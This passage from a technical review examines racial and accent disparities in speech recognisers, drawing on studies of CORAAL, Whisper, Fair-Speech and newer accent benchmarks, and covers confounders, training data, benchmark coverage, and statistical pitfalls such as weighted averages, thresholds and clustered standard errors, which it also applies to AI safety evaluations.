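Koenecke and colleagues mentioned the tapes but thought them unlikely to affect the main results. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) tested this in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*. They ran Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI had trained on 680,000 hours of audio, on a later and larger release of CORAAL. When they cut the interviews into single utterances, Whisper had a WER of 56% in Princeville and 25% to 27% at two sites in Georgia, where interviewers had recorded digitally.

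Li and colleagues then found a documentary film, shot with professional equipment, in which Black residents of Princeville talk about everyday topics. Whisper's WER on 316 utterances from the film was 29%, about half its rate on the other recordings from the town. They call this "confounding by provenance", meaning that a recording's source determined both the kind of speech and the quality of the sound.

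The film is striking evidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tape. Film editors tend to choose people who speak clearly, and residents may have spoken more formally to a camera crew than to a linguist. The language in the Princeville interviews was also unusual. The researchers trained small language models on the transcripts from each site, and Princeville's text was the hardest to predict for most of the models. In Washington, CORAAL has both older interviews on tape and newer digital ones. Whisper's WER on whole interviews, including the interviewers' speech, was 22.1% for the tapes and 19.8% for the digital recordings. That difference is small, but Whisper did considerably worse on the tapes when the researchers tested single utterances.

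Digital recordings can also have poor sound. On the Lower East Side of New York, the interviewers recorded digitally but didn't give the interviewee a separate microphone. Whisper's WER on whole interviews there was 26.6%, the highest after Princeville's 33.2%.

Li and colleagues tested no white speakers, so their results can't show how much of the gap between Black and white speakers in the 2020 audit came from recording quality. The audit's own figures give a rough limit on the effect of taped recordings. Weighting each site's median WER by its number of speakers gives about 0.31 for Black speakers and 0.16 for white speakers. Without Princeville, the only site with taped recordings, the Black speakers' figure falls to 0.28 and the gap shrinks from about 15 points to 12, so about four-fifths of it remains. These figures are approximate because medians don't average exactly and the sites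 may have supplied different amounts of speech per person.

The comparison between Washington and Rochester supports the same conclusion. Interviewers recorded speakers at both sites digitally in 2016 for the same corpus, but the site with more features of African American English had a median word error rate 11 percentage points higher.

Even without the tapes, CORAAL and Voices of California differ in other ways. The transcribers marked some speech as unintelligible in 16% of the CORAAL snippets and 11% of the California ones. The CORAAL recordings may have been harder to hear, or their transcribers may have given up more readily. Koenecke and colleagues found nearly identical results when they excluded these snippets, so this difference is a minor concern.

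Transcription style is harder to dismiss as a possible cause of some of the gap. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compares four human transcripts of the same AAE recordings. The CORAAL transcript and one from a commercial service differed most, largely because one contained many words that the other lacked. Transcribers vary in whether they write down repetitions and false starts, and a recogniser that leaves them out will score worse against a transcript that includes them. If the CORAAL transcribers kept more of these words than the California transcribers did, some of the measured gap would reflect transcription style. The audit's cleaning rules removed fillers such as "um", but they don't mention repeated words.

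Later researchers had similar trouble when they compared CORAAL with a different corpus. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024), a study of newer recognisers, lists recording quality and transcription practice among its possible confounders. The researchers also tried to test the recognisers on matched wording, but the two corpora shared only 250 two-word phrases and 39 three-word phrases.

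### Comparisons within one region

Region is another possible confounder, because all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East. Koenecke and colleagues pointed out that error rates were similar in Sacramento and Humboldt County, though the two places are very different, and that errors rose with dialect density. They also called for studies of Black and white speakers from the same region.

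*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial recognisers, as they stood in 2022, on recordings of 16 long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four ethnic groups. One research project had recorded all of them under the same conditions. Each person read a list of words in the sentence "write ___ today", so the wording was the same too.

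| Recogniser | White | African American | Yakama | ChicanX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

On average, Black speakers had a word error rate five percentage points higher than white speakers from the same region. The gap was ten points for Apple and Google, two for Amazon and zero for IBM. Scott and colleagues' figures show a tie on IBM's system, although they write that white speakers had the lowest error rates on every system. People of Mexican descent (the ChicanX group) and members of the Yakama, a Native American people, had higher average error rates than the Black speakers.

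Each group had four people, so one unusual voice can change a result by several points. People pronounce words carefully when they read from a list, so the task probably understates the errors in ordinary conversation, as Scott and colleagues expect.

The researchers also tried to trace the errors to particular sounds, such as the vowels that distinguish "caught" from "cot", and concluded that vowel differences drive the gap, but their counts are too small to support that conclusion. Apple's recogniser made six errors on words where Black speakers kept those two vowels apart and five where white speakers did, out of more than a thousand errors for each group. The study provides better evidence that a gap exists within one region than of which sounds cause it.

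In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) recorded real conversations between patients and nurses during home visits in New York City. Everyone wore the same model of clip-on wireless microphone, so both place and equipment were constant. The researchers then transcribed the speech of five Black and five white patients. Amazon's general recogniser had a median WER of 50% for the Black patients and 33% for the white patients, and Amazon's medical version had 54% and 37%. Whisper had high error rates for both groups, at 75% and 72%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

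The error rates are high partly because the software sometimes assigned a patient's words to the nurse. The sample is also small, at ten people, and their illnesses or habits of speech could account for some of the difference. But cassette tape and a separate recording project can't explain the 17-point gap here.

Fair-Speech, a much larger data set, allows a direct adjustment for noise. It contains 26,471 voice-assistant commands from 593 people who reported their own ethnicity. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) estimated how loud the voice was relative to the background in each recording and removed the part of the error rate that this could predict. Differences between ethnic groups remained in all 34 combinations of Whisper model and numerical precision they tested. The ratio of error rates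 between the worst-served and best-served groups rose by 15% on average, so noise had slightly reduced the measured disparity. The estimate doesn't capture echo or distortion, so Ginjala and colleagues don't claim to have fully ruled out recording quality as an explanation.

### Changing the training data

Adjusting for confounders can only make a causal explanation more plausible. A stronger test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the gap changes. If recognisers do worse on African American English because their training data contains too little of it, training them on more should narrow the gap.

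Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, tried this on a Google recogniser for spoken search queries. Only about 5% of its original hand-transcribed training data came from southern states, and a program that identifies African American English (AAE) by its sound classified just 2% of that as AAE. They used the same program to find about 8.5 million more AAE queries and trained the recogniser further on them.

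After the extra training, the recogniser's WER on AAE queries fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, while its WER on other queries stayed at 5.2%. On two- and three-word phrases that occurred in both sets, its WER fell from 2.1% to 1.8% for AAE and rose from 1.2% to 1.3% for other speakers. The relative gap on these phrases fell by about half, but a quarter of the narrowing in percentage points came from the slightly worse results for other speakers.

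This is the most direct evidence that training data is part of the cause. However, the same program selected both the training and test queries, so the improvement may be smaller for AAE speakers whom the program doesn't identify as such. The main AAE test set also came from the South and the comparison set from other regions, so differences between their results could again partly reflect region.

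Extra training hasn't removed the gap elsewhere either. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found that a recogniser was less accurate for Black tutors than for white tutors, and that training it on Black speech reduced the difference without eliminating it. When Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on CORAAL, its average WER on held-out CORAAL utterances fell from 34% to 27%. But on the Princeville documentary, whose speakers come from one of the towns in CORAAL, its WER rose from 29% to 82%, although the researchers had expected an improvement.

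### Rules for comparing groups

Herron, Richard and colleagues drew up rules for comparisons of this kind in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), after noticing that published studies disagree. Some find that recognisers do worse for women, some that they do worse for men, and others that it depends on the subgroup.

Several of the rules concern confounders. Researchers should check that recording quality and text difficulty are similar across groups, and compare people who are alike in every recorded trait except the one under study. Herron and colleagues give the example of a test in which 5% of the men but only 1% of the women have Parkinson's disease, which can make speech harder to recognise. The men's higher error rate would then partly reflect the disease. Herron and colleagues credit the 2020 audit with balancing age and gender across the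 two racial groups, but criticise it for not balancing combinations of age and gender, such as older women or younger men.

Whether to hold something constant depends on the question. Equalising the wording is right for testing whether a recogniser has trouble with an accent. But if one group uses different words, a test with identical wording will misjudge how well the product serves that group. The same applies to noise. Poorer people in Fair-Speech were more likely to have noisy recordings. Noise from a cheap microphone is a confounder in a study of accents, but it should be included when measuring how well the product works for people who use such microphones every day.

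Herron and colleagues also want researchers to compute an error rate for each speaker before averaging over the group, so that talkative people don't dominate. What matters then is the number of people. To detect a difference δ between two groups, a study needs about

n = 2 (z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ²

speakers in each, where σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers, and z_α and z_β depend on how much risk of a false alarm or a missed difference the researcher accepts. With a standard deviation of 15 points, a difference of 10 points and conventional levels of risk, the answer is about 35. (The researchers describe a one-sided test, but 35 is the figure for a two-sided one.) Recording each person for longer helps only up to a point, because people differ from one another however precisely a researcher measures them.

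By this standard, the 2020 audit had plenty of speakers to detect a gap of 16 points, which requires about 14 per group. Detecting a five-point gap like the one in the Pacific Northwest would require about 140 per group if speakers varied as much. Speakers there probably varied less, since everyone read the same list, but four per group is still very few. The 13 speakers in Rochester are also too few to establish that their error rate matches Sacramento's.

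Voices change little in middle age, so a speech recogniser should do about equally well on people in their thirties and their fifties. If a study finds a large difference in accuracy between these age groups, the groups probably differ in something besides age.

Herron and colleagues tested three recognisers on Fair-Speech and found warning signs in the raw results. People aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than every other age group. Men's error rates were about twice women's, a much larger difference than most studies find, and native speakers of English did slightly worse than average. The men in the data were far more likely than the women to be African American.

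The researchers then compared only people who were alike in all the other recorded traits. The differences by age and gender vanished, while Black speakers still had higher error rates than average and white speakers lower ones. Ethnicity also explained the odd result for native speakers. Among them, the recognisers consistently had more trouble only with the Black speakers, and errors on their speech had raised the whole group's average.

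## Whether newer speech recognisers have closed the gap

The recognisers that have replaced those in the 2020 audit are trained on far more speech. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, over 300 times as much as Microsoft's research system in 2016. Some researchers expect larger and more varied training data to close the gap between groups without any special effort. Others expect the gap to persist while developers' own tests leave out many speakers.

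The more pessimistic view is about coverage, the range of speakers and conditions that a developer's tests include. A developer who tests every new model on Mainstream US English (MUSE) will notice if errors on it rise and can fix the problem before release, but errors on Ugandan or Vietnamese speakers' speech can rise unnoticed if no test includes those speakers.

### Training on more and broader speech

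The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) gives the optimistic view that a model trained on enough varied audio learns to handle different accents, and that a large, diverse dataset can substitute for a carefully selected one.

Whisper's developers, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), provided strong evidence for this in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. They compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a model trained to transcribe using LibriSpeech's audiobooks.

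| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 WER | Whisper large-v2 WER |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech "clean" | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Common Voice (volunteers reading sentences) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Switchboard | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CORAAL | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| CHiME-6 | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Average of 13 sets, without LibriSpeech "clean" | 29.3% | 12.8% |

The two models tie on LibriSpeech, so their scores there give no sign that Whisper makes, on average, less than half as many errors as the other model on the other sets.

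Radford and colleagues think such scores mislead because people and machines prepare for the test differently. A person who transcribes a LibriSpeech recording usually has not practised on the collection, whereas wav2vec 2.0 had trained on other recordings from it. Models like this could match a human listener on LibriSpeech and still make about twice as many errors elsewhere. Whisper's developers used none of the test collections' own training data, and its best versions roughly matched the listener across all of them. The lack of such training is probably also why Whisper did so much worse on Switchboard than Microsoft's 2016 system, which had trained mostly on similar calls.

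The comparison can't show that training data accounts for the whole difference. Wav2vec 2.0 ran without a language model, while Whisper has one built in. Whisper's developers also wrote the normalisation rules by looking for cases where the scoring penalised it unfairly, and they warn that the rules may favour its style of transcript. A second experiment avoids both problems by training the same medium-sized Whisper model on different amounts of data.

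| Hours of training audio | Average WER on English |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

Each increase in training data lowered the error rate, but the last, a 12.5-fold increase, lowered it by only one percentage point. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model may have been approaching human accuracy, or may have been too small or trained too briefly to benefit from so much data.

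They also compared languages and found that the error rate halves for every sixteenfold increase in the hours of training audio in a language. In symbols, with h for hours,

WER ∝ h^(−1/4)

because 16^(−1/4) is one half. They didn't test whether accents within a language follow the same rule. If they do, a group that supplies a small share of the training audio will keep a higher error rate however large the whole collection grows, as long as its share stays the same.

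The results on African American English (AAE) are consistent with this. Whisper made 54.5% fewer errors than wav2vec 2.0 on CORAAL, close to its average improvement of 55.2%. The error rate on CORAAL went from 6.3 points above the average to 3.4 points above it, but it was still more than a fifth higher than the average. Broad training therefore greatly reduced errors for these speakers without improving their position relative to everyone else. However, the average includes recordings of dinner parties and noisy meetings, so this isn't a comparison with white speakers.

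### Choosing speech from one group

A developer can also look for more speech from the group with the higher error rate, as Google's researchers did when they gave a recogniser of spoken search queries extra training on AAE. Garg and colleagues measured the result by relative disparity:

disparity = (WER on AAE − WER on mainstream English) / WER on mainstream English

On their main test set, the disparity fell from 25.0% to 15.4%, which they report as a reduction of 38.9%. The extra queries were only 1.8% of the untranscribed queries available to Google. On a second test set, from the 70 largest metropolitan areas in the United States, the disparity fell by a much smaller proportion, from 53.5% to 45.4%.

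The choice of queries mattered more than the number. The table shows the results on the main test set, whose AAE speakers were from the South.

| Extra AAE training data | WER on AAE | WER on mainstream English | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 5.2% | 25.0% |
| 5.5 million queries from large cities | 6.3% | 5.4% | 16.7% |
| 3 million queries from the South | 6.1% | 5.5% | 10.9% |
| Both | 6.0% | 5.2% | 15.5% |

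The southern queries helped more than the city queries, though there were only about half as many. Training on them alone also produced the smallest gap between the groups, but the recogniser trained on both sets was more accurate for both groups. A developer who looked only at the gap would therefore have chosen the worse product. Reports should give each group's error rate as well as the gap.

One round of extra training may not be enough. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a research review, notes that AAE varies by region and generation and keeps changing, so developers need to keep updating their models.

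### Sixteen recognisers from 2021 to 2025

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the gap has been closing without such targeted work in *Connecting the Dots*. They ran 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. The developers included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba, and none of them had used these datasets in their published tests. One dataset compares regional accents in Britain and Ireland. Most speakers in the other seven speak English as a second language, and nearly all the recordings are of people reading aloud.

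In each dataset, the researchers took the accent with the highest average error rate and compared it with a standard accent, which was southern British English in the British and Irish set and MUSE in the rest:

gap = WER on the worst accent − WER on the standard accent

The gap, averaged over the 16 systems, ranged from 9 points for Irish speakers to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

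The researchers then computed the rank correlation between the order of release and the size of the gap, which is −1 if every new system has a smaller gap than the one before and +1 if every new system has a larger one. Only the British and Irish recordings (−0.75) and L2-Arctic (−0.60), a set of sentences read by second-language speakers, showed a statistically significant decline in the gap. The gap was still far from closed on both. The system that did best on L2-Arctic's Vietnamese speakers had a gap of 10 points. On the British and Irish recordings, the gap grew again over the last few releases, and the newest system's gap was as large as the average for the whole period.

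The other six datasets provide only limited evidence that the gap has persisted. With 16 systems, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to reach significance, so the test could have missed a gap that was shrinking slowly or unevenly. The results do count against the idea that each generation reliably narrows the gap.

Metzger and colleagues think the reason lies in what developers test. They counted 61 uses of benchmarks in the technical reports for the ten model families. Only 12 involved a benchmark whose creators had explicitly considered different accents of English, and four families reported none. MUSE was always included. The count leaves out CORAAL, which Whisper's developers used, but adding it would only raise the 12 to 13. Companies may also run tests that they don't publish.

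Benchmarks serve partly as regression tests, which programmers rerun after each change to check that what worked before still works. Many of the developers had goals other than setting a record for English. Alibaba wanted its model to perform more kinds of audio task, and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to reproduce Whisper with open data. They reported standard English benchmarks largely to show that they had not lost too much accuracy. Those results can reveal lost accuracy only for the speakers in the benchmarks.

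*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents Meta's Omnilingual, the newest system in the study, which recognises more than 1,600 languages. The paper reports that Omnilingual beat Whisper on 65 of 81 languages in one benchmark, but this measure of progress counts English once, whatever accents its speakers have.

### When a newer recogniser does worse

To measure the harm from untested changes, Metzger and colleagues introduced mean degradation. For one accent, they took every pair of systems in which the later one had a higher error rate than the earlier one, then averaged the increases:

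MD = average of WER(later) − WER(earlier), over all pairs where WER(later) > WER(earlier)

Suppose three systems, in order of release, have error rates of 20%, 10% and 16%. Only the change from 10% to 16% is a degradation, so the mean degradation is 6 percentage points. The measure gives the average size of degradations but not how often they occur, and it excludes improvements.

Two of the eight datasets show how varied the results were. Nkore is a language of Uganda.

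| Dataset | Worst accent | Its mean degradation | Mean degradation for MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences read by university students | Nkore | 14.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 points | 11.6 points |

The worst accent had a higher mean degradation than the standard accent in all eight datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in six. The Speech Accent Archive was one of the two without a significant difference, because the first version of Whisper did unusually badly on its MUSE speakers. Whisper also did badly on the Korean speakers, but earlier systems had too, so the increase in errors was smaller. A group whose speech recognisers have always transcribed badly can therefore have a low mean degradation.

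The largest increase was 65 points, from the second version of Whisper to MMS on the Nkore speakers' short sentences. MMS is a recogniser that Meta released in 2023. Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues wanted it to cover 1,107 languages (*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, 2023), and for most of them the best available source was recordings of people reading the New Testament, usually with one speaker per recording. MMS writes its transcript letter by letter and has no built-in language model to turn the letters into real words. When a Vietnamese speaker said "without a doubt some of them have dinner engagements", it produced "wit dou a doubt some of them hapdiner engagements".

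Meta's own English results show similar errors. On a standard multilingual benchmark, one version of MMS had an error rate of 38.8% by itself and 12.2% with a separate language model, compared with 4.2% for Whisper. Pratap and colleagues accepted weaker English in return for better results in other languages. Across 54 languages, MMS with language models had an average error rate of 18.7%, compared with 44.3% for Whisper.

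The misspelled transcripts suggest that Metzger and colleagues ran MMS without a language model. If so, much of the 65-point increase probably comes from a design that made English transcription worse for all speakers. Accent also mattered, because the increase was considerably smaller for MUSE speakers.

Newer recognisers built to do well on English also did worse than older ones for some speakers. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen led a public leaderboard with an error rate of about 5%, but on the Nkore speakers' readings from *The Little Prince*, its error rate was 10.1 percentage points higher than that of a Whisper version more than two years older. It transcribed one speaker's "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say".

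### Weaknesses in the comparison

Metzger and colleagues chose each comparison accent because recognisers did worst on it, which tends to exaggerate the gap. The short sentences and the *Little Prince* readings come from a collection of 102 second-language speakers from 21 language backgrounds, about five per background. With groups this small, the worst-scoring one probably includes some voices that are especially hard to recognise. The trend is less affected, since the researchers followed the same accent throughout.

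Choosing the worst accent also affects mean degradation, because the same proportional increase adds more percentage points to a high error rate than to a low one. If a weaker system makes 50% more errors for everybody, a group's error rate of 4% rises by two points and another's of 20% rises by ten. The mean degradation would then be five times as high for the second group.

Comparing all the accents is better because it doesn't depend on picking out the worst group. When the researchers ranked them from smallest to largest mean degradation, MUSE was in the first three in every dataset that included it, even among as many as 22 accents. This supports the claim that new systems are steadier on MUSE than on most other accents. However, the datasets overlap, since four come from the same collection. In another dataset, the only MUSE speaker was one of the researchers, who made a single recording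 because the dataset had no native speaker. MUSE's low error rates may also partly explain its steadiness.

The order of release is a poor guide to what users experience. MMS came out after Whisper, but nobody had to switch to it for English. Tracking the best system available at each date would better show how well technology can serve a group. Mean degradation is more relevant to people who don't choose their recogniser, such as callers to a bank that changes suppliers. The new system may recognise their speech less accurately, even though it scores higher on the usual benchmarks.

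The study also provides little evidence about the groups in the 2020 audit, since none of its datasets focuses on AAE. It doesn't include human listeners either, so the results don't show how much of each gap a better recogniser could remove. Most of the 16 systems are dedicated speech recognisers. The study includes some models that combine speech with a language model, but not Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT-4o.

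### Accented English in newer benchmarks

In *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini, GPT-4o and 13 other systems. They collected ten hours of mostly spontaneous speech from YouTube for each of six English accents, preferring recent videos so that the models were less likely to have trained on them. The table shows word error rates for six of the systems.

| System | Indian | Filipino | Singaporean | Chinese | Japanese | Scottish |
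|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (Alibaba) | 7.0% | 10.8% | 12.4% | 14.6% | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 7.9% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 17.3% | 17.6% | 27.2% |
| Chirp 3 (Google) | 8.1% | 12.0% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 18.7% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (Google) | 8.3% | 15.8% | 16.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe (OpenAI) | 17.1% | 38.0% | 35.9% | 66.1% | 38.6% | 43.6% |
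| OmniASR 3B (Meta) | 21.7% | 44.7% | 44.2% | 37.1% | 44.2% | 54.2% |

Whisper large-v3 dates from 2023, yet it beat Gemini 3.0 Flash on all six accents and beat GPT-4o Transcribe by even more, so newer and more general models don't always recognise accented speech better. OmniASR, a smaller version of the Omnilingual system in *Connecting the Dots*, did worst on five of the six accents. Scottish English was the hardest accent for nearly every system, so these difficulties aren't limited to people who learned English as a second language.

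Tu and colleagues conclude that substantial gaps remain between standard and accented English, but their accent test contains no standard English for comparison. The test uses YouTube videos, which can be noisy, and some error rates might be nearly as high for Americans in similar recordings. The differences between accents could also reflect which videos the researchers found. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose models had the lowest error rate on every accent, so someone without a product in the test needs to confirm the ranking of systems.

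The benchmark's results on Chinese dialects fit the idea that recognisers do best on the speech their developers have reason to care about. Alibaba's FunASR-Realtime, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and Google's Chirp 3 all have error rates between 7.7% and 8.1% on Indian English. But on Xiang, a dialect spoken mainly in Hunan province, FunASR gets 20% of characters wrong, Whisper 61% and Chirp 72%. Alibaba has many more customers who speak Chinese dialects than OpenAI or Google does, and probably more recordings of them.

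In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues (2025) tested 19 systems on African accents. They also gave the open models' published scores on the usual benchmarks, which allows some comparison. Their company, Intron Health, makes one of the systems, Sahara.

| System | LibriSpeech | AfriSpeech-200 (read aloud) | African names, numbers and commands | African-accented conversation |
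|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet-tdt-0.6B-v2 (NVIDIA) | 1.7% | 30.2% | 41.9% | 11.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 2.0% | 26.5% | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | not reported | 26.5% | 37.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe (OpenAI) | not reported | 24.7% | 52.5% | 15.0% |
| Sahara V2 (Intron Health) | not reported | 11.8% | 11.7% | 12.0% |

LibriSpeech and AfriSpeech-200 both consist of people reading aloud, yet Whisper's error rate is 13 times as high on the African recordings. Accent can't be the whole reason, because AfriSpeech-200 includes clinical texts whose medical vocabulary would be hard to transcribe in any accent. On conversations between African speakers, the general systems did about as well as Sahara, and Parakeet did slightly better.

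Canary-Qwen had an error rate of 1.6% on LibriSpeech and 96.6% on the conversations. An error rate so close to 100% often means that a system returned hardly any text. The conversations are long recordings, and their length, rather than the speakers' accents, may have caused the failure.

Sahara's lead is largest on African names, numbers and spoken commands, where its error rate was 11.7%, compared with 35.7% for the best system from another company. Intron Health trained Sahara on African English and also collected most of the benchmark's recordings. If the training data included other recordings from the same collections, Sahara has the kind of advantage that wav2vec 2.0 had on LibriSpeech. Even so, its result shows that a machine can recover most of these words from the sound. Developers of general-purpose recognisers could train on African names too, but they have little incentive to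 do so while the leaderboards they compete on contain mostly North American and British English.

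## How averages and small samples hide failures

Leaderboards rank speech recognisers by their average error, which weights each group of speakers by its share of the test. The same arithmetic applies to a safety test, where the groups may be topics, languages or kinds of request, and the errors are harmful answers.

### The mix of groups

If group g makes up a share w_g of the test and has an error rate e_g, the average error is

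E = Σ w_g e_g

Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 5% for one group of speakers and 35% for another. If 99% of the speech in a test set comes from the first group and 1% from the second, the average error rate is 5.3%. If the product's customers are split 90% to 10%, their average is 8.0%. The averages differ only because the mix of speakers differs, and customers in the second group get an error rate of 35% in both cases.

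The average also hides changes in a small group's error rate. Suppose an update raises the smaller group's error rate from 35% to 70% and cuts the larger group's from 5% to 4.6%. On the 99:1 test, the average falls from 5.30% to 5.25%, so a developer who watches only the average will think the update helped.

An average can also get worse while the product improves for everyone. Suppose the customers change from 99:1 to 90:10 over a year, while the two error rates fall from 5% to 4% and from 35% to 32%. The average rises from 5.3% to 6.8%. To separate the change in the mix of groups from the change within them, an analyst can split the total:

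change in E = Σ (change in w_g) × (average of old and new e_g) + Σ (average of old and new w_g) × (change in e_g)

Here the new mix adds 2.6 points and the better recogniser removes 1.1, which leaves the rise of 1.5.

Worst-group reporting publishes the highest error rate of any group alongside the average, and that rate doesn't depend on how the groups are weighted. But picking out the worst group tends to exaggerate its error rate, as with the accents in *Connecting the Dots*. If 20 groups all had a true error rate of 10%, and each estimate had a standard error of 3 points, the highest estimate would average about 15.6%.

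Herron and colleagues divided the speakers in Fair-Speech, a collection of voice-assistant commands, by every recorded trait at once. Whisper performed worst on a small group of Native Hawaiians, although it did much better on Native Hawaiians as a whole than on Black speakers. The researchers found this surprising and warned that dividing speakers so finely raises the risk of false conclusions. Testing Whisper on new speakers from the same small group would show whether the result was a fluke.

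The researchers also removed speakers whose error rates were more than three standard deviations from the average. Some speakers had average error rates above 100%, which they attributed to individual peculiarities. Removing outliers makes sense when estimating the typical effect of belonging to a group, but in a test meant to find failures, those speakers' results are among the most important.

### Where to draw the line

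In the 2020 audit, the average WER was 1.8 times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers (0.35 compared with 0.19). Koenecke and colleagues assumed that a transcript with a WER above 0.5 is unusable. But the share of snippets above that level was 14 times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers (23% compared with 1.6%).

Both ratios come from the same data. For each group, the researchers drew a curve of the share of snippets whose WER exceeds each level t. The average is the area under the whole curve,

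average WER = ∫ P(WER > t) dt, for t from 0 upwards,

while the share of unusable transcripts is the curve's height at a single point. Moving a bell-shaped distribution a little to the right changes its average modestly but can multiply the share beyond a distant point.

A rough reconstruction shows how much the choice of point matters. The published standard errors, 0.004 and 0.003, imply that the WERs of individual snippets had standard deviations of about 0.19 and 0.14. The table assumes that the WERs were normally distributed with those standard deviations, so its figures are illustrative.

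| WER threshold | Black speakers' snippets above it | White speakers' snippets above it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 79% | 47% | 1.7 |
| 0.35 | 50% | 12% | 4 |
| 0.50 | 21% | 1.3% | 16 |
| 0.65 | 5% | 0.05% | over 100 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the reconstruction comes close to the real figures of 23% and 1.6%, a ratio of about 14. At other thresholds, the ratio could be almost anything from less than 2 to more than 100, so it depends on the choice of threshold as well as on the recognisers. An auditor should therefore choose the threshold before seeing the results, based on how people will use the transcripts.

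Koenecke and colleagues averaged each snippet's WER over the five recognisers before counting, so the 23% doesn't describe any one product, either. The share was probably higher for Apple's recogniser, which had the highest average error, and lower for Microsoft's.

Safety tests have the same problem when a judge, human or machine, decides which answers count as harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a judge that flags borderline answers will find a higher harm rate in the same model than one that doesn't. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found that organisations use different judges, numbers of attempts and reporting conventions. A model with a 1% harm rate in one company's report may therefore be no safer than a model with a 3% rate in another's.

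### Many recordings from few people

The 2,141 snippets from Black speakers in the audit came from 73 people, an average of about 29 each. A second snippet from the same person adds less information than one from somebody new, because a recogniser that transcribes someone poorly once will probably do so again.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of language-model benchmarks, credits to Kish:

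design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of snippets per speaker. The correlation ρ measures how similar the error rates of one speaker's snippets are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than those of snippets from different people, and 1 if they are all the same. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

Koenecke and colleagues don't report ρ, so this example uses an illustrative value of 0.3. For the Black speakers, the design effect is 1 + (29.3 − 1) × 0.3, or about 9.5. This raises the standard error from 0.004 to about 0.012 and makes the 2,141 snippets equivalent in information to about 225 independent ones. The 42 white speakers supplied about 51 snippets each, so their standard error rises from 0.003 to about 0.012.

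The gap of 0.16 remains well above zero, though its 95% interval widens from roughly 0.15–0.17 to 0.13–0.19. Even if ρ were 1, so that each speaker counted as a single observation, the gap would be about five times its standard error.

This correction assumes that the published standard errors treat the snippets as independent. The article doesn't mention adjusting for repeated speakers, and its other figures suggest that it didn't. If the standard error of 0.004 already included that adjustment, the WERs of individual snippets would have a standard deviation of only about 0.06. If the WERs also followed a bell curve, fewer than 1% of Black speakers' snippets would have a WER above 0.5, but the article reports 23%.

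Smaller differences in the audit are less certain. The four-point gap between white men and white women is eight standard errors wide based on the published figures, but only about two after the same correction.

Tests of language models also contain clusters of related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests, with and without allowing for these clusters. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column, calculated from Miller's figures, shows the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

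| Test | Questions | Passages or problems | Increase in standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | about 2,900 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but measures its average score with the precision of far fewer.

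The correction is unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives the usual minimum as about 50 clusters, slightly more than the number of white speakers in the audit. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that both ordinary and clustered error bars were too narrow on small tests.

In safety tests, clusters arise when people write many prompts from a few templates, or when evaluators collect several answers to each prompt. Kaur discusses an example from Anthropic's Claude 2 report. Evaluators collected five answers to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts the model gave at least one answer that they judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt is therefore 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive answers, and we can't calculate the rate per answer because the report doesn't give the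 number of harmful answers among the 1,640.

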